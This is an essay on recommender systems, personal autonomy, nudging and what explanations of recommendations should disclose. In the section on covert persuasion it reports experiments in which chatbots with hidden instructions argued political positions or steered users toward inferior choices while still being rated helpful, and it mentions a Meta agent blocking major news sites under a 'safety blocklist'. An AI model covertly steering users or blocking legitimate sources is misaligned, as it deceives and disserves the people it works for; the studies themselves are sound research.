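With social media feeds, the question is often whether people are being true to themselves. In *Recommended Selves*, Etienne Brown (2025) divides this authenticity into two parts. One is volitional alignment, which is acting on desires that one reflectively endorses, as Frankfurt required. The other is self-understanding, because people can hardly follow their deeper desires if they don't know them. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to paint.

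Brown thinks current feeds do badly on alignment because they learn from behaviour, which does not show whether people endorse what they do. He also cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without any reward, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day. Many people evidently want to use their phones less than they do. In Frankfurt's terms, some of their scrolling is alien to them, and explaining why the feed recommended each post would not change that.

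Brown makes a case for explanations that is based on self-understanding and does not rely on premise 5. People draw conclusions about themselves from what a system shows them. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bi characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. Brown considers this a real benefit because House treated the recommendations as raising a question and answered it herself, rather than relying on the recommendations alone.

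People can be wrong about why a system shows them something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and begins to avoid her relatives. She sees the posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live. Brown concludes that a system should tell people how they resemble the "similar users" it mentions. Farah needs to know whether the similarity is in what she does or where she lives.

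Farah knows her reason for avoiding her relatives, and it fits what she cares about, so her decision is not alien to her in any of the senses discussed so far. But her reason rests on a false belief about herself. Marta could make the same mistake if she concluded from being given bookbinding that she is a solitary person, when she was given it because the class was half empty. She would then have a good reason to want an explanation, even though the decision to enrol was her own.

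Brown also accepts that unexplained advice can be useful. If he told his partner to take a new job without saying why, she would have reason to listen, since he has known her for fourteen years. It would be better to add that she has the potential to be a good manager, because then she could consider whether that is true and whether she cares about it. Brown's view is more modest than Bartmann's and more plausible. It also treats self-knowledge as something people get partly from others, which is a strength because they seem to know themselves poorly without help.

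### When people misidentify their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 people which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked about it directly.

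Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer what influenced their choices from common ideas about what usually influences such choices, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing it directly. In a related study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, students judged a job applicant from a file, and the researchers varied details such as whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The students' accounts of what had swayed them mostly failed to match what really had, but they did match the guesses of people who had never seen the file. The students were fairly accurate only about what had influenced their judgments of the applicant's intelligence.

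In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks objected that position may have had only an indirect effect in the stockings study. If shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last, they would tend to end up on the right. They would then be correct to say that they had compared the stockings and had not cared where they were. Rodway, Schepman and Lambert (2012) also found that people choosing among identical pairs of socks favoured the middle one, so the preference for the right is not universal.

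In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested what they call choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter when counting people who later said they had suspected something. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for real choices.

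The group has found similar results outside the laboratory. At a supermarket, shoppers who had chosen between two jams or two teas detected fewer than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. In another experiment, 160 people filled in a questionnaire about moral principles, and the researchers secretly reversed the meaning of two statements. When participants discussed their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements. This finding is more troubling for theories of autonomy than the supermarket one, because moral principles are supposed to be among people's deeper commitments.

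Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces. Participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps when an interviewer had first helped them describe in detail how they had made the choice. So people may have better access to their decisions than the original results suggest, but they don't normally use it.

The experiment shows that people can sincerely and fluently give a reason that had nothing to do with their choice. But missing a swap does not show that someone had no reason for the original choice. The man may have had an excellent reason and forgotten it within seconds.

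Christman reviews other evidence for the same conclusion. People credit themselves with their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, and they misjudge their own motives much as they misjudge other people's. He also discusses Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, whose hero, a married man, is in love with his cousin Sue. Jude's jealousy is a better guide to his feelings than his reflection, which leads him to decide that they are merely a friendly concern for a relative.

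Premise 5 implies that the shopper's choice is alien to her, because she does not know what made her choose the stockings on the right. If people are usually like her, the same is true of a great many choices of jam, jobs and partners made without a recommender system. The premise was meant to identify a danger in automated recommendations, but it would then apply to ordinary life in general.

### Causes and reasons

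Bartmann could accept this and say that autonomy is rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have on any plausible account, from an ideal that perhaps nobody fully reaches. If Premise 5 is about the ideal, it is a weak basis for a demand on companies, because a decision can fall short of the ideal without anything having gone wrong.

He might instead point out that nobody keeps the shopper from knowing her own reasons, whereas a company that could explain its recommendations but doesn't is withholding the reasons from its users. This is a fair complaint about some companies, whether or not it holds machines to a stricter standard than people. But it concerns how the company treats its users, and doesn't show that their decisions are any less their own than the shopper's choice is hers.

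Christman replies that his test asks whether people would feel alienated from their motives as they themselves understand them, so it does not require accurate self-knowledge. He also distinguishes two kinds of authority that people have when they speak for themselves. One comes from knowing their own minds best, and the other from its being their place to say what they stand for. The evidence casts doubt only on the first. He developed this distinction for political debate, where citizens have to be able to state their own values. Something like it applies to Marta, who can say "I chose bookbinding" and answer for the choice even if she is a poor judge of what went on in her head.

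A more direct reply separates causes from reasons. The shopper did not know that position affected her choice, but position was not her reason for it. If she needed stockings and the four pairs were equally good, she had a good reason to take one of them and was mistaken only in believing it was the best. It is normal not to know a cause of one's decision, and this need not make the decision any less one's own. The word "alien" better fits a decision for which the person has no reason they could endorse, which is much less common.

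This suggests changing premise 5 to say that a decision is alien to people if they have no reason for it that they could endorse. But choice blindness shows that having such a reason is too easy. The man with the wrong photograph was happy to endorse a reason that had played no part in his choice. If any reason people can come up with afterwards is enough, hardly any decision will be alien, because people are so good at coming up with them.

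A better version of the premise is therefore that a decision is alien to people if nothing they would endorse as a reason for it played a part in making it. Marta's enrolment is not alien by this test, because her friends' good experience was her reason for trusting the system, and without it she would have read the catalogue. She could be wrong about this, as anyone could about their motives, but the system's opacity gives her no special cause for doubt. Her reason could also be unreliable if the college had paid her friends to praise their courses, so she has an interest in knowing that their praise was genuine.

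The revised premise still applies to the man who bought a new car because the salesperson told him to and has no idea why he listened. If nothing he would count as a reason led him to buy it, it is hard to see how the decision was his. Telling him that the salesperson was thinking of fuel economy would give him a reason to keep the car, but it would not change how he came to buy it.

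## Influence on choices before deliberation begins

Marta had her own reason for enrolling in bookbinding, but she never compared the course with the other 239 in the catalogue, because the system had already filtered them out. Much of a recommender's influence comes before a person begins to compare options. Economists and philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of influence as nudging.

### Nudges and recommendations

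In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people's decisions depend heavily on how their options are laid out, which they called choice architecture. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* quotes a definition of a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way" without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria can put fruit at eye level and cake somewhere less convenient, or a state can make citizens organ donors unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein called their programme libertarian paternalism because it steers people towards what is good for them but leaves them free to choose otherwise.

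Computer scientists often describe recommender systems as tools for "digital nudging". Bartmann thinks this is only partly right, because a nudge rearranges a given set of options, while a recommender also determines which options a person sees. Customers in a cafeteria can see the cake even if it is placed out of the way, but a car buyer may see only the few cars that the salesperson walks up to. Bartmann does not object to recommenders doing this, since people facing millions of items want help narrowing them down. He also warns that digital nudges need not benefit the person nudged. For instance, the payment app Square preselects a tip, and customers have to opt out if they don't want to leave one.

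Rearranging options is harder to distinguish from removing them when there are a great many. As Bartmann points out, a search engine may list millions of results, but most people look only at the first few pages. The four-hundredth result is available in theory, but almost nobody will see it.

### Judging a recommended item for oneself

People can judge recommended items for themselves. A reader can try the first few pages of a recommended book and decide whether she wants it. Bartmann considers the objection that it therefore seems not to matter how the book came to her attention, and replies that a different principle of selection would have given her different books to judge.

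Suppose an online shop sells 10,000 books and shows each reader ten. It could pick the ten that similar readers finish fastest, or the ten they are most likely to reread. The two lists share only two books, so together they contain 18. The shop shows the first list. The reader samples all ten books, judges each one perfectly and buys the one she likes best, but she learns nothing about the eight books that appear only on the second list. If each of the 18 is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 44 per cent chance (8 in 18) that she never saw it.

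Bartmann is right that judging the items is not the same as judging the selection, but it is less clear that this makes the reader's decision any less her own. She really did buy the book because she liked its opening chapter, and her problem is that she doesn't know what she missed.

Explaining each recommendation would not help her much with this. If she read that a book is there because she finished a similar one, she would still know nothing about the eight missing books. Learning the shop's standard would help more. If she knew that the shop favoured books people finish quickly, she could guess that it was leaving out long, slow ones and look for some. A button that sorted the books by the other standard would help most, because it would show her the missing titles even if it explained nothing.

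### Bookshops and libraries

A small bookshop might stock 5,000 of the millions of books in print, and few of its customers know how the owner chooses them. Libraries also preselect their books. If people cannot choose autonomously without knowing how their options were selected, hardly anyone has ever chosen a library book autonomously. The reply that unexplained preselection undermines autonomy would therefore wrongly count many ordinary choices as non-autonomous.

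Customers may usually have a rough idea of a shop's standard for selecting books, especially if it has "Crime and Mystery" over the door. But customers with no idea seem just as capable of choosing a book for themselves.

Online selections differ from person to person. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) asks what would happen if Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria were arranged differently for each customer. This would be difficult with real food, but websites do it all the time. In a bookshop, everyone sees the same shelves, so a customer can notice that there is no poetry and a friend can confirm it. Someone whose app never shows poetry may assume that little of it is published. Susser adds that people stop noticing familiar tools, as someone hammering pays attention to the nail and not the hammer. A regular user of the app may forget that it selects which books to show.

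These are good reasons to worry more about apps than about bookshops, but none of them concerns whether people know the standard used for selection. Bookshop customers can see roughly where the selection ends, and they know there are other shops. An app could offer something similar by letting people see an unpersonalised list or what it shows to someone else. Knowing the rationale is therefore one way to cope with preselection, but readers can often manage without it.

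### The recipe service

The recipe service that Bartmann discusses only highlights the healthier meals and removes no options. This is close to a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's original sense, but Bartmann considers it manipulation.

He takes his definition of manipulation from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), which describes it as hidden influence. In their account, manipulators intentionally and covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. The influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion are more open, since people usually know when someone is arguing with or threatening them.

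The recipe service doesn't clearly fit this definition. The user can see the green border on the lentil stew but not its purpose, which would be easy to find out if the settings page mentions it. Susser and colleagues think it matters whether a nudge exploits a vulnerability or tries to correct one, and that depends on the user. The border helps someone who has been trying to eat better but gives in whenever a photograph of lasagne appears, while it exploits a weakness in someone who is happy with lasagne and clicks on whatever has a border. Bartmann's description fits the second user better, because he assumes that the service works by tapping into biases.

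Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative about nutrition labels, but they call the cafeteria's arrangement "plausibly manipulative", though they allow that its benefits might justify it. Their view of the cafeteria seems about right for the recipe service too. But the service could avoid the charge of manipulation by adding one line of text about the highlighting, so its good results justify not telling users only if the highlighting would stop working once they knew.

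Even if the service does manipulate its users, they may not have lost any autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* in the same journal, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. A user who makes the stew because there are lentils in the cupboard might be an example. This user has reason to complain that the company has not been honest, but still decided what to have for dinner.

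### Nudges as reasons

Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that most nudges work as unspoken recommendations, and that following a recommendation is often rational. He therefore rejects the common objection that nudges bypass reasoning.

One of Levy's examples comes from a study in which lung specialists read about a patient. When they decided from scratch, 54 per cent ordered a scan, but when they read that someone had already ordered one, 71 per cent let it go ahead. The researchers put this down to an irrational bias towards leaving things as they are. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence that the scan is worthwhile, so an undecided specialist has good reason not to cancel it.

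Elections are harder for Levy to explain, because candidates listed first on a ballot get a small advantage even where officials draw the order by lot. He thinks voters treat the top position as a recommendation, a sensible habit that misleads them when the order is random. The effect is strongest among voters who know little about the candidates, as one would expect if they were looking for advice.

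If Levy is right, Marta reasons much as the specialists do when she takes a film's position in the row as a sign that it is good. His argument gives the recipe service weaker support. A user who sees a border around the stew will probably take it to mean that the stew is tasty or popular, when the company means that it is healthy, so the user follows a recommendation the company is not making. Levy accepts that badly chosen defaults and misleading presentation can undermine autonomy, because they give people bad reasons. On his view, the problem with an unlabelled border is that people may misread it, and adding the words "healthy choice" would fix that without any explanation of how the service selects recipes.

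### Exploiting good reasoning

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic to Levy but thinks he says too little about how nudges work for anyone to tell when they are misfiring. Parmer proposes that nudges work through heuristics, simple rules for deciding based on a few considerations. One such rule, satisficing, is to take the first option that is good enough.

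A row of films is a nudge for a viewer who tends to satisfice, or choose the first option that is good enough, because it presents the films in an order. She is nudged when she comes to a film that is good enough, and she performs a nudged action if she then presses play. She may also be nudged but keep looking, for example if it is her birthday and she wants something really good.

Satisficing can be good reasoning, since nobody can compare thousands of films in one evening. Parmer suggests three requirements for responsible nudges. The heuristic should suit the situation, it should draw on the person's own view of what matters, and the person should be able to abandon it when they see a better reason to act differently. A tired viewer scanning a row of films could easily meet all three.

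Whoever arranges people's options can take advantage of their good reasoning. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better ones, at about the same price, by the tills. Customers pick up the first snack that is good enough. They reason well and know why they chose it, but the grocer has still got them to buy a worse snack for his own benefit. Parmer considers this manipulation and notes that it works better when customers are content with their own motives, because then they have no wish to resist.

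The grocer's customers know the reasons for their decisions, which is a problem for the claim that people lose autonomy because they don't know those reasons. Parmer concludes that the grocer leaves their ability to guide their own actions intact and undermines their autonomy in some other respect, though Parmer does not settle which. One could also say that the grocer takes advantage of them without affecting their autonomy at all.

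Either way, he could put up a sign saying that the snacks by the door earn him the most money. The sign would reveal nothing good about the snacks, but it would give customers a reason to walk on to the tills. Parmer considers it an open question whether this reason would stop people from following the heuristic.

### Telling people about the nudge

Psychologists have studied the closely related question of whether nudges still work when people know about them. *Nudgeability* (De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021) reviews the evidence. In a typical experiment, researchers preselect an option, such as a contribution to a climate protection fund. They tell some participants that the preselected amount might influence them, or that its purpose is to encourage larger contributions.

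These disclosures did not significantly weaken the nudges, whether they revealed a nudge's existence, purpose or mechanism. In one study, twice as many people kept the preselected option when told about the nudge, perhaps because they felt less deceived. In another, with hypothetical course choices, a default worked better when participants learned that the university administration had set it. This fits Levy's view that people treat defaults as recommendations, because a recommendation is more useful when people know who made it.

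The recipe service therefore has little excuse for hiding the nudge, because it could probably tell users about it and still get them to eat lentils. Bartmann should welcome this, since he wants people to be able to make sense of their choices and does not object to healthy eating. But if people choose the same thing whether or not they know about the nudge, its effect did not depend on secrecy, and disclosure may do little to protect them from a nudge that is bad for them.

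People's own preferences seem to protect them better. De Ridder and colleagues conclude that nudges work only when they favour something the person already wants, or at least doesn't mind. The grocer's customers did want a snack, so their preferences would have given them little protection.

The evidence is limited because most of the experiments used defaults and most asked about hypothetical choices. Telling people that a default is meant to help the climate is also very different from telling them that it is meant to increase a shop's profits. In line with the review, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that labelling political messages as the work of an AI or a human expert made no difference to how persuasive they were in a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Most participants believed the labels,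 but this result has a similar limitation because the labels revealed only who had written the messages, not what the writer was trying to achieve.

People also seem to mind nudges less than they expect to. In research that de Ridder and colleagues describe, participants who imagined a nudge thought it would harm their autonomy, but others who encountered the same nudge did not report less autonomy. Bartmann could reply that people can lose autonomy without noticing, though that makes it hard to say what evidence would count against him.

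### Covert and open persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence over a much longer period. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters from three American states four weeks to get used to it, then divided the voters at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

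Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. On a three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations respectively, and the smaller one was only just detectable.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in its group never saw a mention of it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did raise the subject, the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Allowing for people who never received the covert arguments only doubled the estimated effect, to 0.068 standard deviations.

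The open conversation was longer, stuck to the subject and took place just before the researchers measured people's opinions, so the comparison does not show that openness made the arguments more persuasive. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the main covert effect. Covert persuasion may therefore be weak mainly because chatbots seldom get people to talk about the right subject for long enough.

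People who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to think that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it.

Still, the experiment is good evidence that influence can be powerful without being hidden. People rated the open chatbot as far more intent on persuading them than a chatbot that talked about autumn, yet it changed many of their minds. If the threat to autonomy depended on how far an influence moves people, open persuasion would be the greater threat. Bartmann would presumably say that the threat depends on the kind of influence, and that people who lose an open argument have at least had a chance to weigh the reasons. Measuring how much opinions changed cannot show that he is wrong.

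But the covert chatbot gave people reasons too. Suppose someone turned against basic income because the chatbot mentioned that it might discourage people from working. They could truthfully give that as their reason, but they did not know that the chatbot had instructions to argue for the same side every time. Much like the reader with ten books, they could judge the arguments they saw but not how they had been selected. Hiding the instructions mattered because it left them with no particular reason to look for the other arguments.

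People also often use recommender systems to find out what to choose, which gives these systems a ready opportunity to influence the choice. A smaller experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues is closer to this situation. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that 233 people consulted AI advisers about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option increased preferences for it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three-quarters of the participants still called these advisers helpful.

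The researchers compared these advisers with a neutral one, not with one that admitted what it was doing, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect depended on secrecy. Much of it probably did, because someone who learned that an adviser was trying to get them to buy an inferior fitness tracker would have an excellent reason to ignore it, even without knowing which features it had considered.

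## What an explanation of a recommendation has to contain

Streaming services already explain some recommendations with captions such as "Because you watched" followed by a film's title. Bartmann thinks these captions give no rationale. They name a film the viewer has seen but don't identify which of its features mattered, such as its genre, actors, director or even filming locations.

A caption like this can still be useful. Suppose Marta finds the Danish drama under the caption "Because you watched *Anatomy of a Fall*", a French film about a murder trial. She remembers enjoying the arguments in court, so she watches the Danish trailer to see whether the drama has any. The caption has helped her find a reason of her own, but she doesn't know whether the service recommended the drama for that reason. It may have matched the two films because both have subtitles.

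Bartmann wants the service to name the features it used. This is reasonable when the features have names, but many systems work without named features.

### A score with no named features

Matrix factorisation is a common form of collaborative filtering. The program starts with a record of which films each viewer liked, and gives every viewer and every film a short list of random numbers. To predict how much a viewer will like a film, it multiplies each of the viewer's numbers by the film's corresponding number and adds up the results. It compares its predictions with the record, adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this until the predictions stop improving.

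Real systems use many numbers for each film, but two are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a viewer ends up with (0.9, 0.2), film A with (0.8, 0.1) and film B with (0.3, 0.9). Their scores are:

- Film A: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- Film B: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.45

Film A therefore comes first. The whole calculation is visible and easy to follow, but it contains no good-making characteristic, because nobody specified what either number should measure. An engineer could list the films whose first number is high, notice that most of them are slow and sad, and label that number "melancholy". The label would be the engineer's guess, and the program would give the same scores without it.

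The record of likes doesn't even settle which number contributed most to film A's score. The first number contributes 0.72 of the 0.74. But the program could equally well have given the viewer (0.38, 0.84), film A (0.40, 0.70) and film B (−0.54, 0.78). These are the same three points turned through the same angle, much as turning a map changes which town is at the top but not how far apart the towns are. The scores are still 0.74 and 0.45, so this version fits the record exactly as well, but the first number now contributes only 0.15 of film A's score. A service therefore has no main feature to disclose as the reason for this recommendation.

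X uses a similar calculation on a much larger scale. Bekavac and Mayer describe a part of its code that sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 clusters and scores how well a post matches a reader by multiplying and adding in the same way. Some clusters may correspond to groups people would recognise, such as fans of one football club, but the published code doesn't show what any cluster represents.

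### A score built from named features

A content-based system can avoid this problem. Suppose a service gives Jonas a weight of 0.5 for long unbroken takes, 0.2 for courtroom settings and 0.1 for films under two hours. The Danish drama has long takes and a courtroom but runs for 130 minutes, so it scores 0.7. Nobody can rotate these numbers like the points on a map, because the service decided in advance what each one stands for. The service could truthfully write "Because it has long unbroken takes" under the film, and Jonas could adopt that reason.

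This is close to what Bartmann wants, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that a label's name is weak evidence of the criteria behind it. Their example is Muse, Meta's AI agent, which receives reports that blocked web addresses are on a "safety blocklist". The list includes the sites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press. On X, the language model Grok can mark posts as "slop" or "low quality", but the published code does not define either term. If X told readers that it had ranked a post lower for being low quality, it would be naming a feature, but readers could not compare X's idea of quality with their own.

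Long takes are easier to check for because anyone can recognise one. A caption that names a feature therefore works best when the viewer can check that the film has it.

### Three things a company could disclose

Bartmann's requirement could mean at least three things. It could require a company to disclose what its system maximises, the main features behind a particular recommendation, or everything that produced it.

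An explanation has to include **what the system maximises**, which Robbins calls a proxy for the good in his 2023 chapter on recommender systems. A chess program can maximise wins, but a feed has to maximise something like clicks or replies. If a system recommends French fries and the customer orders them, the system has succeeded by its own measure, even though steamed broccoli would have been better for the customer. Robbins thinks hiring systems can be circular, because they count a candidate as good if the company hires that candidate.

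The proxy often depends on how a company makes money. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a platform that charges advertisers per click may care more about getting users to interact than about keeping them on the platform longer.

A user who knows the proxy can judge what the recommendations are good for. Disclosing the proxy would satisfy the weaker version of premise 3, which requires people to have some idea of what a recommendation is reliable at. It would also satisfy Bartmann's own version if the rationale is the company's standard. But it would not satisfy premise 6, because the proxy is the same for every film and reveals no features of any of them. Jonas, for example, cannot adopt "you are likely to finish it" as something good about the Danish drama.

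Disclosing the proxy might matter more than disclosing features when a system is meant to change what people want. Robbins reports that Google built a recommender for YouTube to maximise engagement over time by predicting which videos would expand users' tastes. A viewer might have their own reason for watching each new video and still want to know that the company was trying to change their tastes so that they would watch more.

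The most natural reading of premise 6 is that an explanation must disclose the **main features** behind a recommendation. This would also satisfy the version of premise 3 about adoption, if the user values those features. If the user doesn't, the disclosure may still be useful, just as it is useful to know about a salesperson's commission. The code that X released in 2023 boosted posts by authors who paid for a blue checkmark, multiplying their scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. X could have told readers, "This post ranks higher because its author pays us." The payment is no evidence that the post is good, so knowing about it would give readers a reason to discount the post's position.

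That sentence would have been much harder to write two years later. Bekavac and Mayer found that in the 2025 code these multipliers had been removed or no longer ran. The ranking model now takes the author's checkmark as one of its inputs, and the code doesn't show whether the checkmark raises or lowers a post's score. A company that has replaced a written rule with a trained model may have to investigate its own system before it can name the main features.

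An explanation could disclose everything about how a system makes its recommendations. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised something like this in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes his commitment to publish all the code that determines which posts and advertisements X recommends. Complete disclosure would satisfy the wording of premise 6 but would do little to satisfy premise 3, because people have to compare the rationale with their own ends, and nobody can do that with the 615,000 lines of code that Bekavac and Mayer examined.

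X's code release could also mislead people, because it included old code that the current system no longer ran, such as filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A reader could easily have concluded that X still used these filters. X had also added a language model to the system, and even publishing that model would not let outsiders reproduce every result, because an auditor who ran it again on the same post might get a different label.

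Disclosing more than users can read helps people whose job is to check the system. Bekavac and Mayer found that Grok can label a post's political leaning and that X can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts it shows each reader, though this logging is off by default in the published code. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and they found nothing in the release that contradicts this. A reader who asked why a post was in their feed would not have learned about the label.

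Whether one of these disclosures counts as an explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, ask why a car is red. It may be red because it reflects light of certain wavelengths, because someone painted it, because red is the owner's favourite colour, or because the dealer had only red cars left. All of these could be true, but the wavelengths wouldn't help someone wondering why a friend who hates red had bought it. On their account, an explanation has to be relevant to the purpose of the question and let the hearer act in a more informed way.

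By this test, Jonas needs to know about the long takes to decide whether to watch the Danish drama, and what the service maximises to decide whether to keep taking its advice. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, similarly distinguishes explanations of a single result from explanations of a whole model. It also lists other questions people ask, such as "why not?" and "what if?". The bookshop customer's question is why she was not shown eight of the books she might have liked, and she cannot learn that from captions on the ten books she did see.

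### Approximating a model near one case

If engineers cannot read the main features off a model, they can try to estimate them from outside. A well-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain why a model gave the Danish drama a high score, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the film's record, for example without the long takes, without the courtroom, or without either.
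2. Run the model on each copy and note the score.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum of a few features to these scores, counting the copies most like the original most heavily.
4. Report the features with the largest weights.

Suppose the model gives the original film 0.74. Without the long takes the score falls to 0.50, without the courtroom it falls to 0.70, and without either it falls to 0.46. The weighted sum then has a weight of 0.24 for long takes and 0.04 for the courtroom, so the explanation is that the film scored well mainly because of its long takes. Jonas could read this explanation as easily as a content-based score.

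LIME cannot do this for a purely collaborative system, because such a system has no record of the film's features to alter. LIME can only alter Marta's viewing history, perhaps by removing one film at a time. If removing *Anatomy of a Fall* lowers the Danish drama's score the most, the explanation will be that Marta watched *Anatomy of a Fall*. This is the same explanation as the caption that Bartmann found inadequate, although LIME provides better evidence for it.

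Even with named features, LIME describes the model only near one case. The weight of 0.24 does not commit the service to counting long takes in favour of other films, as a standard of Hare's kind would, and the model may give long takes no weight in a comedy. Jonas can adopt long takes as his reason for watching this film, but he has not learned a standard that the service applies to films in general.

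The explanation may also be false. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* cites an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that a completely faithful explanation of a model would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere. The paper gives the example of a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, an explanation might name age when the system used ethnicity. Such an explanation would often predict the system's output correctly but still hide its use of ethnicity, which is what people most needed to know.

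Besold and Uckelman allow a practical explanation to be only approximately true. That seems acceptable for films. If the model actually recommended the drama because it is Danish, and Danish films in its catalogue tend to have long takes, Jonas still gets the long takes he wanted. But an approximate explanation is not acceptable for prisoners, who cannot challenge the use of their ethnicity if the explanation mentions only their age. Rudin would instead use models that people can read, and she thinks these may not always be less accurate.

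### Finding what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have led to a different output. One way to find such a change is to try small changes first, then larger ones, until the output changes. For example, a service might tell Marta that the Danish drama would not have come first if she had stopped *Anatomy of a Fall* after ten minutes.

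This method also works on the two-number system. Film B overtakes film A if the viewer's second number rises from 0.2 to above 0.5625, where both films score about 0.78. This explanation is accurate but of no use to the viewer, because the second number has no meaning.

Counterfactual explanations are more useful when the inputs have names, mainly because people can then see how to change their recommendations. If a viewer learns that cartoons would disappear from the top row without the film their nephew watched on Sunday, they can delete that film from their history. This gives them some control over the system, which Bartmann also values, but they still don't learn what is good about any of the films on offer.

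The smallest change that would alter a recommendation also doesn't always involve the most important feature. Suppose the Danish drama narrowly outranks another film, mostly because of its long takes. Adding two minutes to its running time might be enough to put it second. Jonas could then be told truthfully that the film would have come second if it were two minutes longer, but he would be wrong to infer that the service had recommended it for being short. He would learn more from LIME's weights, which at least show that long takes counted in the film's favour and by how much. Either method can suggest a characteristic for him to test against his own standard, though neither can show that the system has one.

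### Whether machines should explain more than people do

People usually explain their decisions in a sentence or two, which usually satisfies others. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that many proposals for explaining algorithms unfairly require more of algorithms than we require of people. In their example, Mary stays home on Saturday night because she has had an expensive week and is saving to buy a home. Nobody asks for an account of her neurons, which would be far too long and wouldn't help anyone understand her decision.

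Zerilli and his colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining what something does. One can describe its physical make-up, describe how its parts work together, or treat it as having beliefs and desires, which Dennett called the intentional stance. The explanation about Mary uses the intentional stance, as do most of the reasons judges and officials give. Zerilli and his colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should be similar, identifying the few factors that mattered and showing why the system produced one result instead of another.

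Zerilli and his colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they object to requiring access to a system's inner workings when people cannot give access to their own. A committee of the British House of Lords had recommended delaying some uses of deep neural networks until these systems could produce a "full and satisfactory explanation" of decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life. Zerilli and his colleagues think this could keep the best systems out of medicine and law, where they could do the most good, while doctors and judges keep relying on hunches they cannot fully explain. Researchers whose work The Psychologist describes also object to holding more accurate algorithms to higher standards than people. As the magazine points out, someone still has to show that the algorithms are more accurate.

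Bartmann could agree with much of this. He asks for good-making characteristics, the kind of thing people mention when they explain a choice, rather than a list of a model's weights.

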